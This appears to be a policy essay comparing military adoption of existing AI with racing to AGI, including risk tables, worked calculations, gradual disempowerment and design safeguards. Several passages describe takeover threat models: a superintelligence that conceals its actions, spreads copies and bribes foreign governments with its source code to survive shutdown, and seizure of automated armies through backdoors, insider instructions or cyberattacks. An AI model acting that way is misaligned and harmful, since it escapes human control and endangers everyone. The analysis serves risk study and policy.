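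Others think the danger is small or distant. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Without one, people would have more time to find and correct faults. Fearon asks how people can usefully define a superintelligence they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence.

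In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that sells AI may gain from describing its products as powerful, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. But a limit on capability, if enforced, would also restrict what OpenAI could sell.

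## Accidents that can be recovered from and losses that cannot

Experts disagree so much about the odds of losing control of AI that this risk cannot be compared with the risk of military accidents on likelihood alone. Accidents are far more likely, and some have already killed people. Preferring the risk of accidents could still make sense if countries can recover from accidents but not from loss of control.

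### What makes a disaster recoverable

A society can recover from a disaster if its institutions survive, can find out what went wrong and still have the power to correct it. Nothing can bring back the children killed in Minab, but the United States can still publish its investigation, correct its target lists and punish negligence.

Whether a society can recover from a disaster depends on more than the disaster's size. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet West Germany and Japan had working governments and growing economies about ten years later. A coup backed by an army of loyal robots might kill almost nobody, but the resulting regime might last indefinitely because no one could overthrow it. A large nuclear war would probably count as irreversible even if humanity survived, since it could destroy the governments that would have to learn from it.

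| | Accidents with military AI | Loss of control of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nearly certain over several years | Unknown; experts disagree widely |
| Scale | Usually from one aircraft to hundreds of deaths, but far more if an accident starts a major war | Possibly everyone |
| Time to notice | Often minutes or days, longer for errors hidden in a database | Possibly too late, because the system may hide what it is doing |
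| Ability to stop | A crew can switch off a battery, and a commander can ground a fleet | Perhaps none once copies have spread |
| Chance to learn | Good if governments investigate honestly | Good after near misses, perhaps none after the event itself |

The main argument for preferring adoption is that a military accident usually does limited damage and people can learn from it, whereas they might never recover from the first real loss of control over an AI. But some frontier AI accidents are recoverable too. OpenAI, for example, tightened its containment after the incidents of 2026.

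Stopping a superintelligence could be much harder than stopping those models. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario in which the system sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promises to help them dominate the world. The country that built it could then switch off all its own data centers without stopping the system.

Military AI may also be less limited than the table suggests. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, argues that small drones designed to find and kill people could become weapons of mass destruction. If each drone cost $100, half failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400. Killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a shipping container. For comparison, Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*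 puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000, although people still pilot most of those drones.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 75 percent chance that autonomous killer drones would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035, according to Founders Pledge. A country could recover from one such attack, but nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build the weapon.

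### A worked comparison

Suppose that racing to AGI carries a 2 percent chance of irreversible loss each year, a figure invented for this example. If the yearly chance is *r*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about 18 percent over ten years.

A yearly rate makes sense because the danger may be spread over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe while a later, more powerful one is not, and that a government could prevent misuse for years and then fail.

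Suppose a country halves the frontier risk by adopting existing AI instead of racing, but its military AI adds some irreversible risk.

| Strategy | Frontier risk per year | Added by military AI per year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2% | 0% | 18% |
| Adoption instead of racing | 1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Adoption instead of racing, with more dangerous military AI | 1% | 1% | 18% |
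| Adoption as well as racing | 2% | 0.2% | 20% |

Adoption lowers the total only if it reduces the frontier risk by more than military AI adds. If military AI adds 1 percent a year, the advantage is gone. A racing country would probably field some military AI too, so the third column should include only the extra risk from fielding more. The zero in the first row therefore means no extra risk.

Recoverable accidents barely affect the result, which depends almost entirely on the chance of irreversible loss. Suppose military AI accidentally killed 1,000 people a year, or 10,000 over the decade. If irreversible loss meant the death of all 8 billion people, cutting its chance from 18 to 11 percent would reduce expected deaths by more than 500 million. The accidents would outweigh the benefit of adoption only if adoption reduced the yearly chance of extinction by less than about one in eight million.

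Some readers will distrust a calculation in which a guess about extinction outweighs deaths that people can count. Anyone who thinks AGI could never escape human control should leave that risk out and judge adoption by its accidents, its military value and the danger of war.

The example also assumes the rates stay constant. If slower development only postpones the danger, a yearly risk of 1.2 percent will add up to the same 18 percent total after about 17 years. The delay is valuable only if researchers and governments use it to make AI safer.

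### Could a clash between machines become a nuclear war?

The most obvious objection is that a flash war between drones could grow into a nuclear war, which would not be recoverable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money, until millions of drones guard disputed borders. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by programming stricter red lines into the drones. These automated policies are narrow in scope at first but trigger excessive retaliation. This story is not evidence, but better engineering would not remove the danger it describes, because leaders could deliberately give up their room to compromise.

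Aguirre adds that designers of weapons that fight other weapons have an incentive to make them less predictable, because an enemy who can predict what a drone will do can exploit it. But a navy also wants to be able to predict what its own drones will do, and less predictable drones are harder for it to test.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that these weapons save soldiers' lives. Suppose replacing soldiers with machines saves *N* lives in a war but raises by *d* the chance of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people. The replacement saves lives on average only if *N* is greater than *dM*. If it saves 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people (the low end of Aguirre's range), a rise of 0.005 percentage points would cancel the benefit. This calculation does not establish that autonomous weapons would cause such a rise.

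The same reasoning helps test the worked comparison. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. The highest estimate works out to about 0.7 percent a year over 30 years. If military AI raised that risk by a tenth, it would add 0.07 percentage points a year, well within the 0.2 points in the example. Military AI would have to more than double the chance of nuclear war to cancel adoption's whole advantage.

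However, that margin depends on the invented 2 percent for racing. If the yearly risk from racing were only 0.2 percent and restraint halved it, the same 0.07 percentage points would offset most of the benefit.

Racing also makes nuclear war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert if it merely believed a rival's AI could find them. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are falling behind, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A fair comparison should therefore count nuclear risks from both strategies.

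### Weapons without soldiers who can refuse

Adoption could also give a misaligned AI, or a few people, the means to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which human soldiers and police restrain a government. They can overthrow it or let others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas drones built to obey would have attacked. The coup collapsed within days.

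Aguirre points out that a robotic weapon able to disobey an illegal order might also resist its commanders when they are right. But if it cannot disobey, an existing barrier to atrocities disappears.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including hidden backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. A foreign enemy, employees of the company that built the system or the country's own leaders could attempt it. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to an enemy because hacking the system that commands a drone fleet could give the attacker control of the drones, while bombing their base would only destroy them.

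A safeguard against misuse by one group can make misuse by another easier. The White House's June 2026 ban on companies disabling or changing military AI without permission makes it harder for a company insider to sabotage or take over the system. But if a president tried to use the system to stay in power illegally, the same ban would stop the company from switching it off.

An automated army would remove a large obstacle for an AI trying to take over. The AI might not need autonomous weapons, since it could pay mercenaries or persuade people to help, and the weapons would not be enough if people still controlled the fuel and ammunition. People planning a coup might give a misaligned AI an opening, because they would have to trust it with weapons while getting rid of the soldiers who could stop it.

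This danger is limited today because drones need people to charge, arm and launch them, and a few thousand small quadcopters would not be enough to govern a country. The danger would grow if armies automated repair and supply as well as combat. Mechanics can help stop a coup by refusing to prepare aircraft, so even logistics software that looks harmless could weaken this protection if it replaced enough of the people who could refuse.

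In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that human control over warfare is "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. If that is right, even a government worried mainly about the dangers of AGI has reason to care how its army uses AI now.

### Replacing the race or adding to it

Military adoption of existing AI reduces the risk from AGI only if it replaces some of the race to build it. If a government buys drones and targeting software while its companies develop AGI as fast as before, it faces the risks of those systems as well as the risk from AGI, as in the last row of the worked comparison.

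Whether adoption replaces racing depends on what the government would otherwise have done. If Congress had been about to fund the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Commission proposed, but spent the money on drones and maintenance software instead, frontier development might go more slowly than it would have with the program. But buying more drones would not change the race between companies if Congress was never going to fund the program.

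The United States looks closer to the second case, because the Pentagon buys its best models from companies that are still trying to build AGI. Tegmark's proposal in *The Hopium Wars* would restrain those companies, but Horowitz and Kahn's would not.

Adoption could also make it politically harder to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range developers know how to handle. When tests show that the next system would leave that range, somebody must be able to stop it, an ability Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". If the armed forces had already built their plans around the next system, generals might join the companies in opposing a pause.

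Adoption might also give leaders less reason to gamble on AGI, if it made them confident that existing AI could defend Taiwan. This is plausible, but the public record has no clear case of a government that slowed frontier AI development because its military had become better at using existing AI.

A serious replacement policy would therefore need a separate limit on frontier development. For example, a government could refuse to fund a crash program, require developers to show that a more capable model is controllable before training it, and spend the savings on tested military systems. It could withhold the funding and buy the tested systems without China's agreement. Restricting its own companies would be harder if leaders thought China would overtake them.

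### Do armed forces learn from accidents?

Armed forces have a mixed record of learning from military accidents. Central Command tightened its checks after Minab, but the Navy repeated on the Gettysburg some of the mistakes the Army had made with the Patriot missile system.

Scharre told TIME that accidents with weaponized AI "will happen". He admitted that his worry about accidents was a minority view in national security, where people tend to prioritize staying ahead of competitors. If most officials think this way, they may accept an accident as a result of moving fast rather than see it as a reason to change the system.

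Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have made them behave as if deterrence will always work. A navy might relax the limits on a drone fleet because the fleet has patrolled safely for five years, even though it has never faced the kind of crisis in which those limits matter.

For accidents to be recoverable, armed forces must remain able to stop using a system and change it, which is a lower standard than learning perfectly from accidents. But repeated failure to learn would raise the chance that one of many small accidents escalated into a large war. Publishing investigations and paying for independent testing therefore help prevent irreversible losses as well as ordinary accidents.

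### Many small delegations

Even if every accident were recoverable, people could still lose control gradually. Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for when many reasonable decisions to rely on AI add up to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. This does not require a sudden leap in capability or a power-seeking AI.

An army might first use AI to summarize reports, then to draft plans and later to choose among them. Each step would save time, and the army could reverse it by giving the work back to officers. But after 20 years, few officers might know how to plan a campaign without the software, and an army that tried might be destroyed by a rival's automated one. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for war to become too fast for people to control. That would leave time to prevent it, but armies might also gradually get used to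 giving up control.

The loss could spread from the army to the rest of society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have extended education and political rights partly because they needed capable workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would need its citizens less. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write the laws and predict protests.

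Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes the problem worse, although people also resist new technology, organize against it and change its course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to go through. The largest disruptions might come before AI is powerful enough to cause them directly, because people react to what they expect it to do.

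This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and the Senate's attempt to write limits into law are examples of resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that those who resist may lose to competitors who do not, and that companies growing rich from AI could use their money to influence politics. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers after Anthropic refused, which fits their first point.

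Resistance is also least likely to work if the army has already automated the forces that would suppress it. By the time a society notices the problem and protests, it might be too late for the protests to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Still, nobody has observed the whole process, so its likelihood is as uncertain as that of a sudden loss of control.

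Gradual disempowerment weakens the case for adoption more than an ordinary accident does, because it can come from the wide and effective use of AI that adoption aims for. But racing does not avoid the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count gradual disempowerment among the dangers of racing, since more capable AI would give people more reasons to hand over decisions and less time to notice what they were giving up.

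An army could check whether it can still reverse its adoption of AI by turning the AI off during a major exercise. If its staff could still supply the troops and plan operations, even slowly, the army could return to working without AI. If they could not, it would find out that it relied too heavily on AI before an enemy or a faulty update exposed the problem.

### Design choices that keep military AI recoverable

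Physical limits can work even when software fails. A drone that carries 30 minutes of fuel cannot fight for a week, whatever a hacker or misaligned AI tells it to do. An army can also store explosives separately from drones and require people to load them. These limits make a force slower to respond to a surprise attack, so they suit drones in a warehouse better than missile defenses on a ship.

Human authorization must involve people who have enough time and information to refuse. For a drone with terminal guidance, authorization has to come before the radio link fails. Launching thousands of armed drones should require approval from more than one person, preferably from organizations with different loyalties, because a single commander could be mistaken or part of a coup. Approving software updates needs similar checks, since one update could change the behavior of the whole fleet at once.

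**Separating military AI from nuclear command** limits how far an accident can spread. Founders Pledge notes that Biden and Xi committed to human control over nuclear launches, and that the United States wrote the same position into law a few weeks later. Separation should also cover less obvious connections, such as passwords or update servers shared between a conventional drone network and nuclear forces. Armed drones should stay away from a rival's missile submarines, because tracking the submarines could look like preparation for a first strike.

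**A narrow function** makes a system easier to test and less useful to anyone who takes it over. Software that can only follow a truck in a video cannot plan a coup or write code for its successor. Armed forces seem to be giving up this protection faster than any other, because general-purpose models are so useful. A headquarters could recover some of it by giving each model only the data and tools for one job, so that a model that forecasts spare parts could not also send orders to drones. The restricted model would be less convenient, and the officers who use it would probably ask for it to have more access.
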